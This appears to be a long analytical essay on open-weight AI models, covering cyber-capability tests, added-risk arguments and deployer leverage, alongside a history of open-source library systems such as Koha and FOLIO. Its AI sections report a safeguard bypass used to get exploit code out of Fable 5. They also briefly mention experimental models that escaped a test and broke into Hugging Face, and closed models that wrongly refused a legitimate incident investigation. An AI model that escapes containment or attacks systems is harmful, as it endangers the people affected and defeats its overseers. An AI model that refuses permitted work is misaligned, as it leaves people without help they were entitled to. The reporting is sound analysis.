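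Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models tried to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

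The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). Someone who switched from K3 to the filtered model would still get a much better hacking tool.

The timing of the filtering may be one reason. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with a lot more training. If K3 had already learned about hacking from its original training, filtering the later material could not remove that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their text before training began. General coding skill probably also contributed, because a model good at finding ordinary bugs can also find some that attackers could exploit.

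Outside testing confirmed that the filtered model was still strong at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute ran it on three cyber ranges, simulated networks on which people or models can practise attacks. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June 2026. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range.

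Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API on 23 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. For about 12 days, it could have monitored customers and withdrawn the model if something had gone wrong. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, proposes making such a period a deliberate part of a release. The release would start with monitored access and vetted security researchers, then open further as evidence accumulates. Twelve days would reveal some obvious problems but is short compared with the eight months of cases in Anthropic's report.

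### How much risk does a new release add?

Moonshot told reporters that it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne. Developers of open-weight models often argue similarly that people should judge a release by the risk it adds beyond that of models already available. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one barely inconveniences them, while honest users lose the benefits.

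*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. Researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible. For biology, they gave it tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which participants break into a prepared system to find hidden text. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" level for biological risk. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models.

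Thinking Machines Lab made a similar assessment of its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. It ran its own tests and a worst-case fine-tuning study, and four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk. But it calls a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". A model that is no more capable than its rivals could still make misuse easier if it is cheaper to run or simpler to customise. The company also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound would help someone misuse it.

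The answer depends on what a developer uses for comparison. On Moonshot's test, the unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's open-weight model, while the released version fell slightly short of it. By that measure, even modest filtering made an important difference. On the institute's ranges, however, the released version was the strongest open-weight model yet.

Comparing an open-weight model with a closed one can also understate the risk the open one adds. Claude Mythos 5 was already available when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, but anyone trying to misuse Mythos had to get past Anthropic's filters and investigators. Someone who downloads a model of similar ability faces neither. For this reason, the UK AI Security Institute tracks how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones at hacking. In July 2026 it put the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months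 for most of 2025. Defenders can use that time to fix their systems before the same abilities are available without a vendor's controls.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that the baseline for the added-risk test rises with each release. If each new model can be 5% more capable than the best one already available, each developer can truthfully say that it added little, but after 15 releases the newest model is about twice as capable as the first. Özcan and colleagues also object that developers judge their own releases without outside oversight. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests.

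Supporters of open release can point out that earlier warnings have not fully come true. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, and some commentators predicted disaster if criminals obtained it. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) argues that Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 later reached Mythos's level and that there was little public sign of major harm more than a month after its release. Lambert had written that an accidental release of Mythos would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

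Then a wave of serious software flaws appeared, which some people called "Black October". Lambert largely stood by the earlier view but admitted being nervous about it and gave more credit to those who had predicted instability. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox, but a criminal would still have had to attract visitors.

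The same models help defenders find and repair flaws. Saxe argues that defenders have the advantage because they outnumber attackers, own more computing power and can check software before releasing it. The argument is more convincing for a large software company than for a small library running an unsupported version of Koha, where an attacker with a capable model may exploit a flaw before anyone repairs it.

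A lack of visible harm is also hard to interpret. If someone uses Claude to attack a hospital, Anthropic may find the evidence in its logs and publish it. But if the attacker uses a private copy of GLM-5.3, the public will learn of the model's part only if investigators recover evidence from the attacker's machines or the attacker talks about it.

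## Did open source give libraries more power over their suppliers?

Open source has made it much easier for a library to change the company that supports its ILS, but changing the system itself is about as hard as ever. Many Koha libraries left LibLime, once the leading Koha company in the United States, and kept their software. Georgia's public universities spent more than two years preparing to replace a proprietary system with an open-source one, then cancelled the move.

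### What ties a library to its supplier

Catalogue records are fairly easy to move, because most systems can import and export the standard MARC format. Current loans, unpaid fines, orders and the details of electronic subscriptions are harder to move because each product stores them differently. Staff have to match the old categories to the new ones and check the results. Lucy Harrison's *Welcome to GUGM* (2025), a presentation by the director of the Georgia universities' library consortium, lists 25 tasks that each library should have finished by mid-April, three months before the planned launch.

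Changing systems can stop a library's ordinary work. Georgia State University Library's *Library Catalog (GIL-Find) Change* warned readers that the library could not buy materials over the summer of 2025 because of the new system.

Contracts usually run for several years, so a library that leaves early may pay two suppliers at once. Add-ons also make it harder to leave. The Orbis Cascade Alliance, a group of academic libraries that uses the proprietary system Alma, has been studying open-source alternatives. According to its *Open-Source ILS Exploration Project Group FY2025* (2025), the study group's tasks included listing every other system that a change would affect, including add-ons from Ex Libris, the Clarivate business that makes Alma.

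A Koha library that only wants a new support company avoids much of this:

| Tie | Moving to a different ILS | Keeping Koha but changing support company |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Extract, convert and check everything | Copy the database to the new company's server |
| Training | Retrain almost all the staff | Little, unless the new company runs a different version |
| Contract | Wait for it to end, or pay to leave | The same |
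| Add-ons | Replace or reconnect them | Keep the open-source ones, but perhaps lose the old company's proprietary ones |

Open source does little about contracts, because the companies that support it also rely on multi-year agreements, as Library Technology Guides points out.

### How LibLime made a private version of Koha

Joshua Ferraro, a former systems administrator at one of the first American libraries to use Koha, led LibLime from its start in March 2005. In February 2007 the company bought the Koha business of Katipo, the New Zealand firm that had written the original program. LibLime got Katipo's copyrights, support contracts and documentation, and the web address koha.org. Katipo could no longer work on Koha. LibLime dominated American Koha support until about 2009, according to Breeding's chapter *Koha*.

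LibLime also had influence over the public version of the software. Shareable reports that one of its employees, Galen Charlton, was the release manager for Koha 3.2. Koha had no fixed release schedule then, so the release manager decided when a new version was ready to come out.

LibLime's larger customers wanted features that Koha lacked. In 2008 a group of 15 academic libraries around Westchester, New York, chose Koha to replace a proprietary system and worked with LibLime to add the features they needed, which produced a fork of Koha. In September 2009 LibLime announced LibLime Enterprise Koha, a hosted version that it would develop on its own, and promised to publish the code for its improvements. Ferraro denied that this was another fork, but developers outside the company treated it as one.

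Koha's licence, the GPL, allowed LibLime to do this because it requires companies to share their changes only if they give the software to others. LibLime ran the program on its own servers and customers used it through a web browser, so the company never gave them a copy. A blog post from the time, *Koha and LibLime and the letter and the spirit of open source*, reports that some customers thought they had paid for code they could see and edit.

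A library on the private version could still leave LibLime, but it could not take the newest features with it until LibLime published them. Libraries on the public version were better off. According to Library Technology Guides, LibLime continued to support them and sold a self-service version of the public code for $299 a year.

### The dispute over Koha's name

In January 2010 PTFS, an American company that also supported Koha, announced that it would buy LibLime (Information Today, *PTFS Acquires LibLime, Expands Its Open Source Capabilities*, 2010). *Harley From PTFS-LibLime* (2010), also from Information Today, dates the purchase to March. PTFS acquired LibLime's customers, koha.org and the US Koha trademark.

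Koha's developers had hoped that a neutral organisation would get the koha.org web address. When that did not happen, they set up their own site, koha-community.org, in February 2010. For a while, an administrator looking for Koha could have taken either site for the official one. In May, PTFS published bug fixes on koha.org.

PTFS said it wanted to end the quarrel, and in September 2010 its chief executive, Yokley (2010), offered to help organise and pay for a non-profit foundation to govern Koha. But PTFS still controlled koha.org in 2017.

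PTFS had also applied to register the name in New Zealand, where Koha began. Patentbuff (2011) dates the application to 15 February 2010. The country's intellectual property office approved it in November 2011, which gave opponents three months to object. PTFS denied hijacking the software, according to RNZ's *US company defends overseas trademark of 'Koha'* (2011).

The Horowhenua Library Trust, which had commissioned Koha, asked PTFS to transfer the trademark application to it. Koha's developers and users had already elected the trust to hold their shared property. PTFS replied that it was considering several organisations and that the trust could submit a proposal meeting PTFS's criteria. The trust, which had been negotiating with PTFS for years, preferred to let the intellectual property office decide, according to Koha Community's *Update 3 : NZ Koha Trademark*.

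The trust won in December 2013. The official who heard the case found that a substantial number of people would probably be confused if LibLime used the name, as Koha Community's *NZ Koha Trademark Case Win* reports. She awarded $3,820 to the trust and $3,550 to Catalyst IT, a Wellington software company that had also objected. The trust later registered the trademark itself. Its lawyers worked without charge, according to Buddle Findlay's *Koha doesn't mean help yourself* (2014).

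The GPL protected every library's right to the code, but not to the name or the web address. Chris Cormack, Koha's original lead programmer, told RNZ that a trademark could have let LibLime restrict who used the name. If the trust had lost, developers in New Zealand could have renamed the software and kept developing it, but libraries would have had more trouble finding it and knowing whom to rely on.

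### The libraries that left LibLime

By the time of the sale, libraries could turn to other companies for Koha support. Brendan Gallagher and Nathan Curulla had founded ByWater Solutions in 2009 and sided with Koha's wider community of developers. Equinox, the main Evergreen company, was also starting to support Koha, according to Smart Libraries Newsletter's *Reshaping the Open Source ILS Sector* (2010).

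According to Breeding's chapter, 177 American libraries with 258 buildings had moved from LibLime to ByWater by June 2017, though another passage gives the number as 180. LibLime still supported 223 libraries that year, so roughly four had moved to ByWater for every five that stayed. This ratio is approximate because some of the 223 had joined after the dispute and other customers had stopped using Koha altogether.

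This is the best evidence that open source gives libraries a real way to leave a supplier. Breeding knew of no major example in 2008, but a decade later there were well over 100.

But leaving LibLime depended on outside developers keeping the public version going and rebuilding its website, and on someone founding a company that libraries could move to. An open-source licence allows this work but doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it.

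It is also unclear whether the customers who stayed gained any leverage over LibLime. Some may have got a lower fee or faster repairs by threatening to leave, but a directory of library systems doesn't record private negotiations.

### Why Georgia's universities stayed with Alma

GALILEO, the consortium that Harrison directs, provides a shared library system for Georgia's public universities. It is separate from PINES, the public library network that created Evergreen. All of GALILEO's members were using Alma by May 2017, according to Library Technology Guides.

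Harrison's slides describe how GALILEO brought open source into its negotiations. GALILEO obtained "some concessions" from Ex Libris when it renewed its contract in 2019–20. In 2021 it asked suppliers of open-source systems for information to find out whether any system was good enough to compete for the next contract. Two companies offered Evergreen and two offered FOLIO. GALILEO then ran a full competition with more than 330 technical requirements.

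In April 2023 it chose FOLIO, hosted by EBSCO, for 86 libraries at 26 colleges and universities. Harrison said the main attractions were lower cost and the ability to influence the software's development. The deal also included several other EBSCO products, which would have created new ties to the company. GALILEO's *FOLIO and OpenRS January 2025 Update* (2025) acknowledged that with open source the consortium would rely on both EBSCO and the other libraries helping to develop the code.

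Then the launch date began to slip. The first round of testing, which ended in April 2025, found several problems:

- Catalogue staff were worried about how FOLIO recorded which copies each library held.
- Reports would need time-consuming programming.
- OpenRS, an open-source system for lending between libraries, was unstable.

EBSCO expected the next version of FOLIO to fix the faults. GALILEO installed that version, but a third of the second-round tests were still failing in June, according to the Regents Academic Committee on Libraries' *RACL Executive Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025). The committee represents the universities' library directors. By August the target date was 16 December. The August minutes record that some testers were frustrated by repeated requests to test and felt nobody was listening. Libraries were also finding errors in the transferred data, such as missing items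 and fines.

On 31 October the directors voted to cancel the EBSCO contract and to renew and extend the one with Ex Libris. The Regents Academic Committee on Libraries' *2025 Fall General Meeting Minutes* (2025) record the vote but not the reasons for it. The earlier test results are a likely explanation. The EBSCO contract required the tests to succeed a month before launch, which probably made it easier to cancel.

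GALILEO lost more than staff time in the attempt. It had planned to pay for a new course readings service with the expected savings from FOLIO, according to the Regents Academic Committee on Libraries' *2025 Spring General Meeting Minutes* (2025). It also had to go back to Ex Libris without a working alternative. Ex Libris knew that the consortium was willing to leave but had just failed to do so. In January 2026 the new contract was still not final, according to GALILEO (2026), and the price does not appear to be public.

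Georgia's experience is weak evidence against the kind of exit LibLime's customers made, because GALILEO was trying to change its software. That would have meant moving data and retraining staff whatever the new system's licence. If GALILEO had completed the move, it could later have replaced EBSCO with Index Data, the other main FOLIO company, without repeating most of that work.

### Other libraries that moved to or from FOLIO

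Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, a Chilean university with more than 10,000 students, completed a move from Alma to FOLIO in 2022, but announced in March 2026 that it would return to Alma. It hoped to automate at least 90% of the processes that staff did by hand, improve searching and work more closely with other libraries in the region, according to Ex Libris' *Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez Returns to Alma* (2026). These may not be all the reasons, because a press release from Alma's supplier is unlikely to mention a discount or any doubts the university had about Alma.

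Libraries want to work with each other, which helps explain why a popular system tends to stay popular. Alma has more than seven times as many customers as the two main FOLIO companies combined, so a university that chooses it is more likely to have neighbours who use the same system and can share records and advice. Alma also had a head start, since Ex Libris introduced it in 2011 and work on FOLIO began in 2016.

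Some large organisations have moved to FOLIO successfully. The Library of Congress has finished replacing many of its old systems with it, and 62 libraries in the MOBIUS consortium started using it in May 2024. Leaving Alma is also possible. Oklahoma State University Library's *A&M Consortium* sets out a timetable for the move, including about a week when staff could not create new records.

Moves like Oklahoma's are rare, however. EBSCO (2026) reported in January that only 10 of the 188 FOLIO customers it counted had previously used Alma, while 48 had used Sierra, an older proprietary system, and 15 had used Koha. An open-source alternative seems to be most useful to a library whose system is near the end of its life. Such a library has to pay for a migration anyway, so it can credibly tell its supplier that it may go elsewhere.

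### Is open source cheaper?

In 2009 SirsiDynix, which PINES had left three years earlier, argued that open-source systems were unlikely to be cheaper than proprietary ones because the licence fee is only part of the cost. A library also pays for hosting, support, upgrades and training, and if it customises the software heavily, it may need programmers whom few libraries can afford. A library with a proprietary ILS already received upgrades through its maintenance contract, but switching to Koha or Evergreen would mean paying for a new installation and converting its data.

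SirsiDynix was right that free software costs money to run. But libraries pay conversion costs when they move to any new ILS, including one from SirsiDynix. These costs discourage libraries from leaving their current supplier, which gives that supplier power over them.

After Vista Equity Partners bought SirsiDynix, SirsiDynix planned to move all its customers to a single product, Symphony, so libraries using its other systems faced a conversion in any case. Library Technology Guides credits the resulting distrust with increasing interest in open source. SirsiDynix ultimately did not force everyone to move, and 597 libraries still use Horizon, one of the systems it had planned to drop.

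The argument about programmers applies mainly to libraries that do their own development, but most American Koha libraries pay a support company. SirsiDynix also claimed that open-source systems had less than half the features of its own. That may have been true in 2009, but Library Technology Guides now considers Koha's features comparable to proprietary products' features. The public library for Akron, Ohio, and the surrounding county recently moved its 16 branches and 1.2 million items to Koha.

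SirsiDynix published no prices to support its claim about costs, and its charts comparing open-source and proprietary software contained no real figures. The evidence that open source saves money is not much better. Horowhenua and PINES both spent less than they would have on commercial products, but they wrote their own software, which few libraries would do today. GALILEO's lower price was for a system it never used. A fair test would follow similar libraries for about 10 years and count their fees, staff time and migration costs, but no such study seems to exist.

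Libraries that never adopt open source may also benefit from it. Breeding's *The Impact of Open Source Library Resource Management Systems* argues that proprietary vendors have to consider open-source competitors when they set prices. This is plausible, especially after GALILEO's competition, but Breeding gives no figures, and the effect would be hard to separate from competition among the proprietary vendors.

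### Who answers the satisfaction survey?

Since 2007, Breeding has asked libraries to rate their systems and the companies behind them. In the 2025 survey, mid-sized public libraries gave Koha, supported by ByWater, the highest marks in every category, including customer support and loyalty to the company. OPALS, another open-source system, came first among school libraries. But large public libraries gave their highest overall rating to Polaris, a proprietary product from Clarivate, and very small ones preferred Apollo, also proprietary. FOLIO scored lower than before.

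Breeding concludes that what a product can do and the quality of the company's service matter more than the licence. The results fit that view, since the top-scoring products vary with the size and type of library. Large libraries also rate every system more harshly, which probably explains part of FOLIO's weaker result, because many of its users are large academic libraries.

The survey received 2,531 responses, one per library, and 74% came from the United States. Participation is voluntary and has fallen, from 4,042 responses in 2016 to 2,220 in the 2026 edition (Library Learning Space, 2026). In 2025, 160 responses came from ByWater's Koha customers and 22 from libraries listed as running Koha independently. The high marks for Koha therefore largely reflect ByWater's service and provide very little evidence about running the software alone.

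High satisfaction also doesn't show that customers have leverage. ByWater's customers may be happy partly because the company knows they can leave, or simply because it does good work. In the survey, only 9.7% of public libraries and about 15% of academic ones said they were interested in changing systems.

### Will libraries come to depend on ByWater?

ByWater now has much the same position in American Koha support that LibLime once had. A LibLime employee managed the release of Koha 3.2, and a ByWater employee was release manager in January 2026. Because ByWater has a stake in Open Fifth, the leading Koha company in the United Kingdom, a British library unhappy with one company may hesitate to hire the other.

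ByWater would find it harder than LibLime did to take control of Koha. New versions now come out on a fixed schedule, and people from several companies check and maintain them. The developers have their own website, and the Horowhenua trust holds the New Zealand trademark. But if ByWater's service declined, its customers would still have trouble switching, because few competitors could take on hundreds of libraries at short notice.

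Mark Noble's departure from ByWater shows how a new competitor can appear. ByWater began supporting Aspen Discovery in 2019, when it acquired the company Noble led. After leaving, Noble and a colleague, Jordan Fields, founded Grove for Libraries. Because Aspen was open source, Grove could start selling support for the same software straight away. If Aspen had been proprietary, ByWater would have owned the code and Noble would probably have had to write a new product.

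Grove now supports about 140 libraries, and Equinox supports Aspen too, so a library that uses Aspen can choose among at least three companies. One of them is run by the person who knows the code best. ByWater has kept most of the market so far. It signed 30 new Aspen contracts in 2025, according to American Libraries' *2026 Library Systems Briefing* (2026), and supports the software in more than five times as many libraries as Grove.

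## Do open weights give deployers more power over AI companies?

Open-weight models probably hold down the price of closed ones, and a deployer's own copy keeps working if the developer shuts down or changes its plans. Deployers have gained much less influence over which models companies build next.

### How a rival model helps customers who stay

Suppose a company pays a vendor $100,000 a year for a closed model that answers customers' emails. A hosted open-weight model would do the work for $30,000 a year, but staff would spend $25,000 worth of time a year correcting its weaker replies. Testing the new model and rewriting the company's instructions for it would cost a one-time $15,000. Over three years, switching would cost $180,000, or $60,000 a year. If the vendor knows this, it has to cut its price to about $60,000 to be sure of keeping the customer, who then saves $40,000 a year without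 switching.

Most small customers never negotiate, but they also benefit if the vendor lowers its list price to keep other customers. Patience (2026) argues more generally in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models can set the price without winning much of the market. The largest customers have leverage even without open weights. Patience notes that two customers provided about a fifth of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026.

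Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates that the lowest price for a model of roughly GPT-4's ability fell about 60-fold in 45 months, halving every seven or eight months on average. Open weights do not account for all of this drop, because chips and software also improved and closed vendors compete with one another. The calculation also covers only models about as capable as the best model of early 2023, so it does not show how the price of the best available model changed.

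The discount is smaller among the most capable models. Mozilla found that on 1 September 2026 the best open-weight model cost 60% as much as the leading closed one and scored three points lower on a widely used index. Those are list prices per token, so the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens each model uses.

According to Interconnects, a newsletter that covers open models, the cost of a task drops sharply once an open-weight model can do it, but the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and people pay extra for those. Price pressure is therefore strongest on routine work. Anthropic's revenue is consistent with this. It still grew by 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Patience, although it had grown by about 147% the quarter before.

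Developers of open-weight models can raise prices too. On 16 August DeepSeek multiplied its list prices for output by 2.3 to 4.6, the first such increase that Mozilla recorded for an open model. Because the weights were public, customers could look for a cheaper host for the same model, much as Koha libraries left LibLime but kept using Koha. Switching helps only if other hosts have spare chips and do not raise their own prices.

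### How good is the alternative?

A much weaker rival puts little pressure on a vendor, and in 2023 open-weight models were far behind closed ones. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, gave Meta's open-weight Llama 2 a combined score of 39.9 on four benchmarks, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 had roughly matched GPT-4o.

Researchers now usually express the gap as the time since a closed model first did as well as today's best open-weight model. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, put the average delay at four months for the first part of 2026. The gap was 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla reached a similar figure from data on the length of tasks models can complete. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the delay in days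 for individual models.

Other measurements are less favorable to open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, including eight whose questions are not public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists separate findings for hacking and for reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly.

| Source | What it compared | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Index of many benchmarks, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
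| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Individual models on 3 December 2026 | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon's Ergo |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |

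The gap may be larger on private benchmarks because public questions end up in training data, or because developers tune their models for well-known tests. A deployer's own work resembles a private benchmark, since no developer has trained or tuned a model on it. An estimate of four months is therefore probably too optimistic for many deployers.

The gap also depends on the job. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 led a ranking for building web pages, based on blind votes by developers. On a test of professional knowledge work, Anthropic's Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. The difference was much larger when models had to find several facts in a very long text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, scored 89%, and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

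For simpler work, the gap may not matter. DevRev, which makes customer support software, built a benchmark of typical office tasks, and its chief executive told Gillin that open-weight and closed models were almost equally accurate on it. A library that wants an assistant to answer questions about renewals could credibly threaten to leave a closed vendor, though a law firm that searches thousands of pages at a time would find it harder to make that threat credible.

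These comparisons assume that the deployer can use the largest open-weight models, which usually means paying a host. Mozilla found that the best model that can run on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that can run on a single GPU scored 23 points below.

### When does self-hosting save money?

The cost of self-hosting is mostly fixed, while a host charges by the token. The break-even number of tokens per year is the yearly cost of self-hosting divided by the host's price per token.

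Consider a company that wants to use gpt-oss-120b for routine work such as summarising phone calls. OpenAI compressed the model so that it fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The chip price below is the early-2025 figure from Solaiman and colleagues. Everything else is an assumption in round numbers, which a real company would replace with its own quotes:

- **Hardware:** two H100 chips at $25,000 each and $30,000 for the rest of the server. Spread over four years, this comes to $20,000 a year.
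- **Electricity, cooling and space:** $5,000 a year.
- **Staff:** a quarter of the time of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, or $50,000.
- **Speed:** up to 10,000 tokens a second per chip, counting both the text the model reads and the text it writes.
- **Alternatives:** $0.20 per million tokens for the same model through a host, and $3 per million for a closed model. Both are averages over input and output.

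Self-hosting then costs $75,000 a year. Dividing that by $0.20 per million gives 375 billion tokens a year, or slightly more than 1 billion a day. The yearly bill at three levels of use would be:

| Tokens a day | Closed model | Open-weight model through a host | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | $21,900 | $1,460 | $75,000 |
| 200 million | $219,000 | $14,600 | $75,000 |
| 1.2 billion | $1,314,000 | $87,600 | $75,000 |

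At 200 million tokens a day, self-hosting an open-weight model costs much less than using the closed model, but paying a hosting provider to run it would cost even less. Nearly all the saving comes from switching models. The saving would be smaller if the company needed an open-weight model close to the frontier, because those cost more to run.

To break even, the two chips would have to run at about 60% of capacity around the clock. A company that used them only during a 40-hour week could average 24% at most, so the chips would always cost it more than using the host. AT&T's 45 billion tokens a day are more than 40 times the break-even volume, though a company of that size would need many more chips.

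Staff account for two-thirds of the cost of self-hosting. If an engineer the company already employs has time to spare, the break-even point falls from 1 billion tokens a day to about 340 million. If instead the host doubles its price, the break-even point falls to about 510 million. Confidentiality may justify self-hosting at any volume, even when it costs more than using a host.

Vendors can presumably do this arithmetic too, and they know how many customers lack the staff to run a model. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, 27% named high infrastructure costs as a challenge with open models, 24% named maintenance and updates, and 22% named a lack of specialised support. A small organisation can usually threaten credibly only to move to a company that hosts open models, not to run one itself.

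### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while only a few trusted partners could use Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, the company received a US government directive barring every foreign national from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own foreign employees.

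Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its other models kept working. The directive was, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models instead of hardware (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*).

The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models, including some much weaker ones, and found they could write the same code.

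Access returned in stages:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic disabled both models |
| 26 June | The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifted the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services |

Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have waited longer, since Anthropic promised only to restore those services as quickly as possible.

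When the service came back, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic sent blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A customer who had tested Fable 5 in its first three days would have had to test it again.

The damage was probably limited because few organisations could have depended on a three-day-old model. A similar order against a model that thousands of businesses had used for a year would be far more disruptive.

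### What would a private copy have protected?

Nobody outside Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running, because the company had never published the model's weights. A deployer's realistic protection was to have another model ready. An open-weight model on the deployer's own server would have kept working throughout the 18 days, though it would have been less capable.

A second closed vendor or Anthropic's older models would also have helped, but one government can pressure several vendors at once. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI then planned to release in stages. A company in Europe or Asia that relied on two American vendors would have had less protection than it thought.

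| Event | Closed model through an API | Open-weight model through a host | Private copy on the deployer's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer withdraws the model | Stops | Continues if the host keeps it | Continues |
| A government orders the developer to block some users | Stops for them, and perhaps for everyone | Usually continues | Continues |
| A government forbids companies to offer the model as a service | Stops | Stops | Continues |
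| A government forbids the deployer to use the model | The deployer must stop | The deployer must stop | The deployer must stop, but nobody can switch it off remotely |
| A server breaks | The vendor repairs it | The host repairs it | The deployer repairs it |

A private copy of a model protects a deployer's access to it but not the deployer's legal right to use it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at certain chokepoints. A law-abiding bank would stop using a banned model even if the file stayed on its server.

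A vendor's safeguards can also interrupt a customer's work. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), leading closed models refused to help Hugging Face's staff analyse the records of the attack because their filters misclassified the investigation as hacking. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. The article's author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models and has an interest in such stories, but the example is good. A deployer that expects to need a model in an emergency should find out beforehand which tasks it refuses.

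### Who can continue an abandoned model?

When the trust that commissioned Koha stopped upgrading, programmers elsewhere kept developing the public version. They needed the source code, ordinary computers and time. If the developer of an open-weight model stops working on it, anyone can keep running the last version, but few can produce a new one.

One obstacle is the lack of information about training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks developers to release certain information about their training data, but Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included it. Without this information, outsiders cannot rebuild a model, though fine-tuning may be enough to update its knowledge of a particular subject.

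Some developers do publish what others would need to rebuild their models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM and Marin as projects that release training data and code along with the weights. Nvidia releases much, but not all, of the data for its Nemotron models. None of these projects is as popular as Kimi or DeepSeek, so a deployer that wants a model others could rebuild may have to accept a weaker one.

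The other obstacle is computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training gpt-oss-120b took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak. If it averages 40% of that, training would take 3.4 million chip-hours, or about 20 weeks on 1,000 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost nearly $7 million.

That covers one successful run, but not staff, data or failed experiments. It would also buy a model of August 2025 quality. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scored 141, while GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scored 158.

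A single library could not pay this, but a national government could. Mozilla's report mentions a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. Small groups can also build narrow models. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand has been making speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Deployers who pool their money could therefore have some influence over specialised models and perhaps over mid-sized general ones. For frontier models, they depend on companies that can spend far more.

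### Developers decide what to release

A library that uses Koha can write a feature, pay for one or try to persuade the other developers. Someone who uses an open-weight model has no comparable way to affect the developer's next release, and the developer may not publish the next model's weights.

Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most popular open-weight families, launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported that month. Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, was already available only through an API, according to Epoch AI's data, although Alibaba was publishing the weights of smaller models at the time.

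Meta divided its models in a similar way in October 2026. It released Muse Wonder, a closed model that competes with the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and three days later published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Patience reports that Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Mac Studios (Apple desktop computers), and that Meta calls it the most capable American open-weight model so far. Two desktop computers would probably serve only a few people at a time, but they cost far less than a server full of GPUs.

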